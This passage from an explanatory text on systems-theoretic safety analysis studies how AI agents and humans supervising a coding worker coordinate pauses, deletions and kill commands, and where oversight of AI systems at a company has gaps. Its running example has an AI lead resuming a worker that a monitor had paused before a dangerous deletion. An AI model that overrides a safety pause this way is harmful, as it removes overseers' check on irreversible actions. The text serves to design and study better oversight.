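Several controllers hold each belief in the table, so the designer also has to decide how closely they must agree. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) addresses this as part of STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method for the early stages of a project, whereas traditional hazard analysis works best late in development. STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document written before engineers have designed the details that describes who will control what. An analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the controllers' responsibilities cover the safety constraints, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

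Fleming's condition for coordination is that controllers sharing a variable must have consistent models of it. One way to write this is:

mᵢ(v) ~ mⱼ(v) for every pair of controllers i and j, and every variable v in Vᵢ ∩ Vⱼ

Here v is a variable, such as whether the worker is running. Vᵢ is the set of variables in controller i's process model, and Vᵢ ∩ Vⱼ is the set of variables in both controller i's and controller j's models. mᵢ(v) is the value that controller i believes v has. The sign ~ means "is consistent with", which is weaker than "equals".

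The shop violated this condition when the lead resumed the worker, because the monitor's model still had it paused.

The lead didn't know the reason for the pause, but this does not violate the condition as written. The reason was in the monitor's model but not in the lead's, so it wasn't a shared variable and there was nothing to compare. A designer who only compared existing models would miss this gap, so it is safer to list what each controller needs to know and check that its model includes all of it before comparing the models.

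The formula also leaves out the real value of v, so a designer has to add Leveson's requirement that each model match the process.

### Identical or compatible beliefs

The simplest way to make models consistent is to give every controller the same information, but then every change has to reach every controller, and each AI agent has to pick out the facts that matter to its job. The alternative is to let controllers hold different but compatible beliefs.

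Suppose the monitor's record distinguishes "paused for a routine check" from "paused because of a dangerous deletion", while the lead's record says only "paused". The records don't contradict each other, but the lead's record merges two situations that require different decisions. The lead can safely resume the worker after a routine check, but not when the worker is about to make a dangerous deletion. A controller's model can be simpler if it keeps every distinction that the controller's commands depend on. Here, the lead needs to know that the pause was about a deletion, but it doesn't need the text of the script that the monitor read.

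Researchers who study human teams have had a similar argument about situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, defines this as perceiving the relevant parts of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In her account, awareness is in each person's head. Team members need whatever awareness their own jobs require, and when two jobs require the same information, both people should understand it the same way. Otherwise they will act on different versions of the same fact.

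Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, also human-factors researchers, treat awareness as a property of the whole system, including its instruments and records. They hold that nobody needs all the information, and that the system works if each person gets what they need when they need it. Two people with different jobs will take different things from the same radar screen, so on this view their awareness can be compatible but not identical. Endsley has replied that shared awareness never meant that everyone should know everything, and that a display can hold data without understanding it.

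The two views suggest different checks, and the shop needed both. On Endsley's view, a designer would ask the lead and the monitor the same questions and compare their answers, which would show that they disagree about whether the worker is running. On Stanton and Salmon's, the designer would trace the messages between the lead and the monitor and find that none gives the reason for a pause.

Psychologists have measured a related contrast in teams. Members with shared mental models have similar knowledge of the task and of one another, while members with transactive memory divide the knowledge up and know who knows what. In a sales team with transactive memory, one member might not have the latest profit figures but know which colleague collected them.

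In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies of such teams. Complementary knowledge, the kind found in transactive memory, was more strongly related than shared knowledge to both how well teams worked together and how well they performed. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, repeated the analysis with 128 studies and found these correlations, corrected for measurement error:

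| Type of team knowledge | Team process (planning, coordination, monitoring) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Shared | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Complementary | 0.44 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that team knowledge accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in performance. This is useful, but most of the variation has other sources.

In the larger database, shared knowledge was ahead of complementary knowledge on performance, reversing the earlier result. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.34 to 0.44 for shared knowledge and 0.23 to 0.35 for complementary knowledge, barely overlap. Complementary knowledge's lead on team process is much less certain, because its interval, 0.26 to 0.63, contains the whole interval for shared knowledge.

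These figures can't settle the argument about awareness. Only four of the original 65 studies measured both shared mental models and transactive memory, so most of the comparison is between different teams doing different tasks. Many studies of transactive memory surveyed members' opinions about their team, while studies of shared mental models often compared how members organised their knowledge. The "shared" category also includes studies of whether members' models matched an expert's, so some of its advantage may come from accuracy rather than agreement. The reported sample sizes are inconsistent, with 4,943 teams in total but 7,775 in the performance analysis alone. Correlations can't separate cause from effect, since good teamwork also builds common knowledge.

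In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2023) analysed 107 studies and found that the relationship between team cognition and performance varies with a team's composition and boundaries. The figures for human teams may not carry over to AI agents.

The beliefs in the shop's table still divide fairly clearly. Controllers need identical beliefs about a few simple facts that their commands jointly depend on, such as who has paused the worker and which model version it is using. Endsley's view fits these facts well because they are short, they change at definite moments, and a disagreement about them can be immediately dangerous.

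Detailed evidence fits the distributed view better. The monitor understands the script, the lead knows how many orders the shop is losing, and the platform team knows how the network is set up. Copying all of this to everyone would give them much more to read and improve few decisions. But every controller needs to know who has which information and how to get it. Over northern Iraq, the AWACS crew divided up the work without agreeing on who would track the helicopters, so nobody did.

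### A generic AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA and STPA to their generic AI company with its internal coding agent. AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so the researchers wrote one from public safety frameworks, risk reports, descriptions of AI models and enacted laws. Where these sources didn't say who was responsible for a governance task, the researchers recorded a gap rather than guessing.

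The control model has 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. It includes 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. The analysis produced roughly 50 findings about missing or inconsistent elements. The public sources give some detail on monitoring and access controls but much less on who sets the rules.

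Four control actions have no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

If an action has no named controller, an outsider can't work out what anyone must believe before taking it, or check whether they would have the information. This is especially serious for pausing the model, since other safeguards may depend on someone being able to pause it in time.

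Even some named controllers have no described source of information. Five of the 21 rows list no feedback channel. One covers the executive safety officer's power to authorise temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete. The sources don't describe how the officer would learn that this decision was turning out badly.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that the sources name someone with authority to expand deployment but nobody with authority to contract it. Their table better supports a narrower finding, that nobody is named for reducing a deployment in response to trouble. In one row, the safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. A separate row, for pausing or restricting a model already in use, has no named controller.

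According to the one source that gives a figure, human review of the monitoring happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Some of the agents' tasks last hours or days. If review starts only when a six-hour session ends, a person would see an action from the first minute about six and a half hours after it happened.

The STPA part of the study reaches a similar problem from the command side. One of its unsafe control actions is a "kill instance" command, which shuts down a running copy of the agent, given after the agent has already produced harmful output. The researchers link this to four general causes:

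- The oversight team recognises the danger, but its approval procedure takes too long.
- The warning is delayed or lost on its way to the team.
- The warning arrives but is buried among routine data.
- Automated systems have already passed on the harmful output before the command arrives.

Better feedback would help with the delayed and buried warnings, but a company that only improved its monitoring could still stop the agent too late. Better feedback wouldn't speed up a slow approval procedure. It would help with output that has already spread, but only if it let the team act before the automated systems did.

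Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents, so they don't rule out that a real developer has an internal owner for every task that seems to lack one. They also used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and another instance of the model to group the scenarios into general types. They therefore present the result as a list of candidates that may be incomplete.

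They also acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same sources. Their own two analyses divide oversight differently. The STECA model separates the automated monitor, the filter that summarises its warnings, the human auditors and the incident response team. The STPA model combines oversight into a single controller, alongside a software engineer and the coding agent. That keeps the analysis manageable, but the model can't show a disagreement between the monitor and the auditors. Someone looking for inconsistent process models would have to split that controller up before listing what each part must believe.

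## Finding combinations of control actions that are unsafe

Suppose the online shop has two complete sets of customer records, the old database and a backup. The lead may delete the backup to save storage, and the platform team may retire the old database. Either step alone is safe because the other set remains. If both happen, the company loses its records. The two commands form an unsafe combination, a set of control actions by two or more controllers that is hazardous when taken together.

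Analysts using standard STPA list unsafe control actions for one controller at a time. They can still record an unsafe combination by including the other controller's command in the circumstances, as in "the lead deletes the backup while the platform team is retiring the old database". But the procedure doesn't prompt them to try such pairs, so they may miss one. The collision over Überlingen came from a pair like this, when the air traffic controller told one aircraft to descend and TCAS told the other to descend.

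*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, a 2014 MIT thesis, introduced an early method for searching the results of an ordinary STPA for conflicts between controllers. Applied to three driver-assistance systems for cars, the method revealed conflicts that would have kept the systems from working together on the road.

Control actions can be unsafe in combination even when they don't conflict and each is sensible on its own. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes software that manages a fleet of drones and proposes a course of action, which a human operator has to approve. If the software updates its proposal too often, the operator keeps restarting the review and approves a plan only when it no longer suits the mission.

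### STPA-Coordination

Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, extended STPA to cover decision-makers who depend on one another. His method, STPA-Coordination, adds steps in which the analyst works out how poor coordination could lead to an unsafe command. As a guide, the analyst uses four cases of flawed coordination and a list of nine coordination elements. Five of the elements bear directly on the shop:

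- **Authority:** The lead and the monitor are peers, so the lead needs to know whether a pause from the monitor is an order or a suggestion.
- **Communication:** The monitor needs a way to send the lead its reason for pausing.
- **Feedback:** Both need to see whether the worker has actually stopped.
- **Predictability:** The monitor should be able to foresee that the lead resumes most paused work within minutes.
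- **Common understanding:** "Paused" should mean the same thing to both.

*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) points out that coordination and communication are different. The lead and the monitor could exchange every message on time and still coordinate badly if each thought it had the final say. They could also coordinate without any messages if both followed a rule that nobody resumes a worker before a deletion.

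Johnson tested STPA-Coordination on plans to bring unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. He compared his results with the official functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of a system fails. STPA-Coordination produced additional hazardous scenarios and recommendations.

Johnson made a matching extension of CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), a method for analysing accidents that have already happened. He applied it to a friendly-fire accident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft. On 22 March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, as SpaceNews reports. The F-16 fired on the battery's radar, according to MIT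 Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), so each side treated the other as a threat.

Official investigators concluded that the Patriot system misidentified the Tornado because the jet's identification transponder had failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules. Besides the transponder failure, an analyst interested in coordination would ask whether the battery had any other way to learn where friendly aircraft were. This matters because the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the batteries were mainly looking for missiles.

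Johnson reports that his analysis improved on the official investigations in identifying influences on the accident and in generating recommendations. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the coordination steps. Scott McCarthy had analysed the Tornado shootdown with ordinary STAMP in an earlier MIT thesis, and comparing Johnson's analysis with the official reports doesn't show how much of the benefit came from STAMP and how much from his additions.

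Later users of the method have produced long lists. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design*, Pennington (2024) studied an AI "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that fights alongside a human pilot, and listed 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. In *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, Matarazzo (2025) derived 139 design constraints for a team of autonomous satellites from just one relationship between a higher and a lower controller.

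STPA-Coordination doesn't rank these results, so a team that can make only twenty changes needs another way to choose them. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies hazards by severity and probability. Shea's *Model-Based Approach* maps the outputs of STPA-Coordination to that standard's requirements, but the mapping alone can't supply the probabilities. Severity is easier to judge, because each scenario leads to a loss that the designer has already listed. In the shop, permanently losing customer records is worse than losing an hour of orders. Nobody has a reliable failure rate for two AI agents misunderstanding each other, so a designer may have to rank scenarios by severity and by how many safeguards remain.

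### Drone trials in Norway

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a course that certifies drone operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. A mission operator assigns tasks and monitors the results, while a vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. The operators swap these roles and manage up to three drones, which can avoid collisions and land by themselves. The five-day course includes a day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flights.

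The researchers analysed two sessions from 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted the first, and the operators completed the second under low cloud and in poor visibility. Data from the course included voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Three problems stood out:

- Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a command was an order or a suggestion from a peer, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks.
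- Alerts such as "new detection" worked but sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed cues or responded late.
- The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when they lost their radio link or ran low on battery. Operators were nevertheless unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether they would continue their current tasks.

The third problem is a flaw in the operators' process models, since the automation was working as intended. More alerts could have shown them what the drones were doing, but would have made the second problem worse. Stensrud and colleagues instead suggest showing task status and each role's authority more clearly, and filtering alerts by priority.

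The study is useful because its authors didn't invent the method and because it includes real flights. However, they work for the institute that runs the drone programme. They write that the resulting constraints and training directly improved coordination, but report no measurements from before and after the changes. The study identifies problems that can occur in a drone team, but not how often they occur.

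### STPA-Teaming and cognitive alignment

In 2024, Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, presented another extension of STPA, called STPA-Teaming. It starts with a description of how the controllers relate to one another, using seven structural dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values | The shop's lead and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human-human, human-machine, machine-machine | Machine-machine |
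| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, mixed | Peer |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative, though one values speed and the other caution |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Local |
| Information exchange | Active messages, passive observation, none | A bare status message |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed |
| Origin | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Designed together |

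Kopeikin also defines nine dynamics, which are things that collaborating controllers do or that change while they work. Eight of them concern commands, authority and connections:

- **Lateral coordination:** controllers coordinate directly, without one commanding the other.
- **Mutually closing control loops:** one controller helps another complete its loop, for example by passing on feedback.
- **Shared authority:** several controllers can give the same command to the same process.
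- **Transfer of authority:** one controller hands a command over to another.
- **Dynamic authority:** the commands that each controller may give change during operation.
- **Dynamic hierarchy:** a controller's supervisor changes.
- **Dynamic membership:** controllers or processes join or leave.
- **Dynamic connectivity:** links between controllers appear or disappear.

The ninth is cognitive alignment, Kopeikin's term for the continuing work of keeping controllers' process models in agreement as the process changes. An analyst can use Fleming's consistency condition to check whether two models agree at a given moment, but a team that meets the condition at the start of a shift can fail it ten minutes later if nobody is keeping the models in agreement.

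In the control diagram that Kopeikin and his co-authors use, each controller has models of the controlled process, its collaborators, other controllers and the environment. For the shop's monitor, these are models of the worker, the lead, the platform team, and conditions such as how many customers are waiting to order. Comparing only the lead's and the monitor's models of the worker would leave the other three kinds of model unchecked. The lead and the monitor could agree on the worker's next step while each expected the other to check it.

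The information-exchange dimension covers three ways a controller can keep its model of another controller up to date: receiving messages, observing the other controller's behaviour, or predicting that behaviour without new information. The monitor could have discovered that the worker was running again by looking at its active programs, even without a message from the lead. The lead could not have observed the reason for the pause, because the monitor's reasoning left no trace in the worker's behaviour. A designer can therefore often rely on observation to track a controller's actions but needs messages to convey its reasons. Prediction needs the least communication, but it fails without warning when the other controller starts behaving differently.

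Process models can also fall out of alignment when controllers join, lose contact or change roles. A controller that joins halfway through a task lacks the history the others share, and one that loses its connection keeps acting on a stale model. If the lead hands authority over the worker to another agent, that agent also needs the beliefs that made the lead's commands safe. Keeping the models aligned also uses capacity. Kopeikin and colleagues include capacity limits for both people and machines in their diagram, and the Norwegian operators' trouble with alerts shows how extra information can exceed those limits.

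To see how common these dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. The systems ranged from drone light shows and flight formations to ACAS-X, a newer collision avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft much as TCAS does. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers caution that the sample isn't representative of all systems, but it does suggest that designers were planning more complicated teams than those they had operating experience with.

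### Sixteen combinations in the shop

After describing the team, an analyst using STPA-Teaming searches for unsafe combinations of the team's commands. If each of two controllers can give or withhold each of two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

Suppose the shop's worker is running, its next step deletes the old records, and nobody has checked the copy. The lead and the monitor can each pause the worker, resume it, do both or do neither. All commands arrive before the deletion, and the worker obeys the latest one.

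| | Lead does neither | Lead pauses | Lead resumes | Lead does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor does neither** | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Depends on order |
| **Monitor pauses** | Safe | Safe | Depends on order | Depends on order |
| **Monitor resumes** | Unsafe | Depends on order | Unsafe | Depends on order |
| **Monitor does both** | Depends on order | Depends on order | Depends on order | Depends on order |

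Four combinations are unsafe, three are safe and nine depend on the order of the commands. These verdicts apply only to this situation. If instead the worker is paused, someone has verified the copy, and the shop has been shut for longer than planned, the danger is a longer outage, so the three combinations with only pauses become unsafe and the three with only resumes become safe.

One combination, in which neither controller acts, is unsafe in both situations. To explain it, the analyst asks what each controller would have to believe for inaction to seem reasonable. Before the deletion, the lead might believe that the monitor allows a deletion only after checking the copy of the records. The monitor might believe that the lead schedules a deletion only after someone has checked the copy. These beliefs conflict because, in each controller's model, the other is responsible for the check.

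Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gives a way to find the causes of such beliefs. The analyst first asks whether the controller's information was correct. Here, the monitor had read the script correctly and knew that a deletion came next, so the mistake was in its model of the lead. The analyst then asks how that belief could have become wrong. The controller might never have updated a default belief, or it might have updated it incorrectly, updated it at the wrong time, or stopped updating it too soon. Both beliefs in the shop were defaults, and neither agent received information that would have corrected them.

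One fix is to require a report that states who checked the copy and when, and to treat the copy as unchecked if there is no report. Thomas applies the same kinds of fault to feedback, so the designer also has to examine the new report for them. It might never arrive, be false, or arrive after the deletion. It might also stay on display after new orders have changed the old database and made the report out of date.

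### Eight orderings

For the nine undecided combinations, the analyst has to compare when the commands start and end. So far, "resume" has been a single event. Suppose the company makes it a go-ahead that lasts until the controller withdraws it, and that a pause lasts until the controller lifts it. The worker follows the latest change. If the monitor acts first and the two controllers use different commands, there are eight orderings. The verdicts again assume that nobody has checked the copy.

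| Monitor acts first | Lead acts second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a pause | Starts a go-ahead | Unsafe: the worker runs |
| Starts a pause | Ends a go-ahead | Safe: the worker waits |
| Ends a pause | Starts a go-ahead | Unsafe: the worker runs |
| Ends a pause | Ends a go-ahead | Safe: the worker waits |
| Starts a go-ahead | Starts a pause | Safe: the worker waits |
| Starts a go-ahead | Ends a pause | Unsafe: the worker runs |
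| Ends a go-ahead | Starts a pause | Safe: the worker waits |
| Ends a go-ahead | Ends a pause | Unsafe: the worker runs |

The first row is the accident from the original example. The last row is easier to overlook. The monitor detects the danger and withdraws its go-ahead. The lead then lifts an old routine pause of its own to tidy up, unaware that this restarts the worker.

Eight more orderings begin with the lead. The designer should also check cases where both controllers use the same command. For example, if the lead has paused the worker for a routine reason and the monitor then pauses it because of the deletion, the lead can restart the worker by lifting its own pause.

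### How the number of combinations grows

With n controllers and m commands each, there are nm choices to give or withhold a command, and therefore 2ⁿᵐ combinations. Three controllers with two commands each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and five controllers with four commands each have 2²⁰, just over a million. The analyst has to judge every combination in each situation that matters.

Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the search. Abstraction means ignoring differences that don't affect the verdict, so that an analyst can judge many combinations together. The shop provides a simple illustration. In the dangerous situation before the deletion, what matters first is whether anyone pauses the worker and whether anyone resumes it:

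| Does anyone pause? | Does anyone resume? | Combinations with two controllers | Combinations with three controllers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 1 | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | 3 | 7 | Unsafe |
| Yes | No | 3 | 7 | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 49 | Depends on order |

A third controller raises the number of combinations from 16 to 64, but there are still only four groups. For the largest group, the analyst also needs to ask whether the last command was a pause or a resume.

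The drawback of grouping is that "someone pauses" doesn't specify who. If the lead's pause can't reach the worker because its access has expired, some combinations in the "safe" group are unsafe, and the analyst has to split the group by controller. Kopeikin's procedure therefore also covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The case where neither agent checks the copy is a gap, and the conflict between a pause and a resume comes from an overlap.

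### Who made the comparisons

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of manned and unmanned aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Johnson compared his own method with official analyses, and it also did better. Thomas, who teaches the newer way of building scenarios, reports that every application of it so far, including Kopeikin's thesis, has found overlooked scenarios.

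These results are encouraging, but finding more scenarios than an earlier analysis did is a fairly easy test to pass. The second analyst can read the first one's results, knows the new method well and may spend more time on the problem. A longer list may also contain scenarios that could never happen.

The results also depend on the analyst. Thomas lists less dependence on the analyst as an advantage of the newer approach over the older one. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours on modelling for their loyal wingman analysis and noted that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system. A method can make sure that an analyst considers the case where neither agent acts, but the analyst still has to think of a believable reason for it.

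A fairer test would give several independent teams the same system and the same number of hours, with some teams using STPA-Teaming or STPA-Coordination and others using standard STPA. Reviewers who didn't know which method each team used could count the realistic scenarios each team found and missed.

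## How an error in one model spreads through the layers

Controllers get many of their beliefs from other controllers. In the online shop, the officer relied on the monitor's report instead of observing the worker directly, so when the monitor's record went out of date, the officer's beliefs did too. Errors can spread between controllers in at least three ways. A fact can change as controllers pass it on, a controller can mistake one observation for several, and each level can overreact to the level below. Simple arithmetic gives a rough size for each effect.

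### Loss in retelling

Suppose a report that the copied records are incomplete must go through four layers to reach the officer, and each layer relays it correctly 95 percent of the time. The officer then receives the correct report 0.95⁴ = 81 percent of the time. With ten layers, the figure falls to 60 percent. For the correct report to reach the officer through four layers 95 percent of the time, each layer would need to relay it correctly 98.7 percent of the time.

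This calculation assumes that the layers make mistakes independently and that no layer repairs an earlier one's mistake. If all four layers get the same facts wrong, perhaps because of an ambiguous word, as many as 95 percent of facts could get through intact. If each layer garbles a different 5 percent, 80 percent get through, so the independent case is close to the worst one.

Repair changes the result more. If each layer also corrects 20 percent of the false reports it receives, four layers deliver the right fact 86 percent of the time. As more layers are added, this figure never falls below 80 percent, whereas without repair it keeps falling towards zero.

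A layer can correct a plausible false report only if it has something to compare the report with. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes common pipelines in which a researcher agent passes text to an analyst, then a writer, then a reviewer. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text, without the source documents or any measure of confidence. The reviewer might notice a contradiction, but it cannot check a wrong number that fits the rest of the text. The paper models the spread of false claims as a Markov process, in which a claim moves between four states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It uses measured values of these probabilities to decide where in the pipeline to put checks.

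*Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which covers chains of two to seven agents, sorts false claims by whether later agents correct, preserve, weaken or amplify them. True warnings can also weaken as agents pass them on. "The copy is incomplete" might reach the officer as "the copy may need checking", which is still true but no longer a reason to stop the deletion.

According to *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), the accuracy of a relay depends mainly on how exactly each agent copies its input, and less on how well it writes. For a few critical facts, a designer could therefore have each layer forward the original wording and a link to the evidence, with any summary alongside.

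### One observation counted three times

A fact can also be passed on accurately but with too much confidence. Suppose the monitor checks a sample of the copied records and concludes that the copy is complete. The check is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the copy is complete. If the officer started with even odds that the copy was complete, the result should raise them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

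Suppose the monitor tells the lead and the platform team, and all three report to the officer that the copy is complete. If the officer treats these as three independent checks, it calculates the odds as 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 percent. But there was only one check, so the correct probability is still 80 percent. The officer expects to be wrong once in 65 cases and is actually wrong once in five, 13 times as often. If the company allows a deletion at 95 percent confidence, the officer would approve it even though the single check doesn't meet that threshold.

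Engineers who combine data from several sensors have the same problem. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call it "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*. A radar station may send its estimate of an aircraft's position to a second station, which combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If the first station treats that result as new evidence, it counts its own measurement twice.

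A standard remedy for counting the same measurement twice is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. Suppose two stations estimate the same quantity, each with a variance of 4, where a larger variance means a less certain estimate. If their errors are independent, the engineer adds the inverse variances to get the inverse of the combined variance, so the combined estimate has a variance of 2. If both estimates came from the same measurement, the true variance is still 4.

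Covariance intersection instead gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x/P = ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂

Here x and P are the combined estimate and its variance, and ω is a number between 0 and 1. With two variances of 4, the combined variance is 4 for any choice of ω. For several quantities, such as an aircraft's position in two directions, P becomes a covariance matrix and 1/P its inverse. As long as neither station understates its uncertainty, the combined estimate doesn't either, however much information the two share.

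Covariance intersection can still combine estimates that are more certain in different directions. Suppose one station's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the stations were independent, the correct figure would be 0.9, so the protection against double counting would make the result look less certain than it is. For a single quantity, choosing the weights to minimise variance means keeping the more certain of the two estimates.

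The officer can treat odds in a similar way. Giving each of the three reports a weight of one third turns 4 × 4 × 4 into 4^⅓ × 4^⅓ × 4^⅓ = 4, the correct odds if all three reports rest on a single check. But if the three supervisors had each run a separate check, 64 to 1 would be right, and the weighting would delay a safe deletion.

Knowing where each report came from avoids that loss. Forsling and colleagues note that keeping track of common information is cumbersome or even impossible in sensor networks. Tracking should be easier between AI agents, because their reports can include the identifier of the check they rely on, which lets the officer count each check once. The officer still can't tell from an identifier that supervisors who ran separate checks share a blind spot because they are built alike.

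AI agents can also respond to repetition as if it were evidence. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of a team's first agent and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In teams arranged as chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In their model, the chance that an agent adopts an error rises with the number of neighbours that repeat it. If each neighbour alone would convince the agent 30 percent of the time, three neighbours would convince it 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent of the time, even if all three got the error from the same source.

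### Overreaction that grows at each level

A third mechanism is the bullwhip effect, a term from supply chains. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined it after noticing that parents bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, while shops' orders to wholesalers varied a lot and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates how much the variation grows, and their book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, also explains the result.

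In their model, a shop predicts demand from the average of the last p periods and keeps enough stock to cover L periods, the time a delivery takes. Suppose L is 2, p is 5, and customers buy ten packs more than usual in one period. The average rises by two packs, so the target stock rises by four. The shop orders 14 extra packs, ten to replace what it sold and four to reach the new target. Five periods later, the surge drops out of the average and the shop orders four packs fewer than usual.

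The wholesaler sees a jump of 14 packs. If it follows the same rule, it orders 19.6 extra, and the distributor above it orders 27.4 extra. Each stage has treated a random surge as partly a lasting change, though none has made an arithmetic error or received a false report.

If demand in one period is independent of demand in the next, the variance of a stage's orders divided by the variance of the orders it receives is at least

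1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The example gives the same figure, since 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. The bound is exact for the first stage if the shop holds no extra safety stock that depends on its forecast errors.

The growth at later stages depends on the information each stage has. If a stage has only the orders from the stage below, Chen and colleagues multiply the ratios. If every stage has the customer demand data, the delivery times add up, so the same formula applies to the third stage with L = 6.

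| Stage | Sees only the orders below: lower bound | Sees only the orders below: exact value | Sees customer demand: exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 13.5 | 6.28 |

The middle column comes from applying the ordering rule repeatedly. It is higher than the bound because a stage's orders aren't independent over time. A large order tends to precede a small one five periods later, and the next stage's rule magnifies that pattern. Sharing customer demand therefore helps more than the two bounds suggest. It cuts the variance at the third stage by more than half, though orders there still vary over six times as much as demand.

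Something similar could happen among AI supervisors. Suppose the worker issues a few odd but harmless commands. The monitor lowers its threshold and pauses the worker more often. The lead sees only the number of pauses and takes away half the worker's tasks. The officer sees only that the lead has lost confidence and stops the project. As in the supply chain, each supervisor infers the state of the work from how the level below reacts, and adjusts its own standard after every change.

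The remedies also apply here. Letting every supervisor see the original commands should reduce the overreaction, and so should judging the worker over a longer period. With shared demand, raising p to 20 lowers the third stage's ratio from 6.28 to 1.78. But a supervisor that averages over a longer period also takes longer to notice when the worker really has changed.

The figure of 9.5 is an example of how fast amplification can grow, not an estimate for any team of AI agents. Orders are quantities in the same unit at every stage, but a pause and a shutdown are different commands, so there is no variance ratio to calculate for the shop. A supervisor can also decide to do nothing, whereas a retailer has to replace what it sells. A lead that responds only to serious alerts would reduce the variation from below, but it might ignore a real problem.

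### Error amplification in teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of AI model, task set and team design. In the independent design, agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator agent hands out subtasks and checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents debate as peers. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets agents send some messages to each other. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

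Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed at 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which quotes both figures, proves another limit. Suppose n agents work on separate subtasks, each fails independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result. The team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. The ratio of the team's failure probability to a single agent's therefore can't exceed n, and the teams in the main experiments had at most four agents.

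The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 instead measure how much extra work coordination failures create. Kim and colleagues estimated this from tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. The failure rates differ much less:

| Design | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Extra-work measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
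| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

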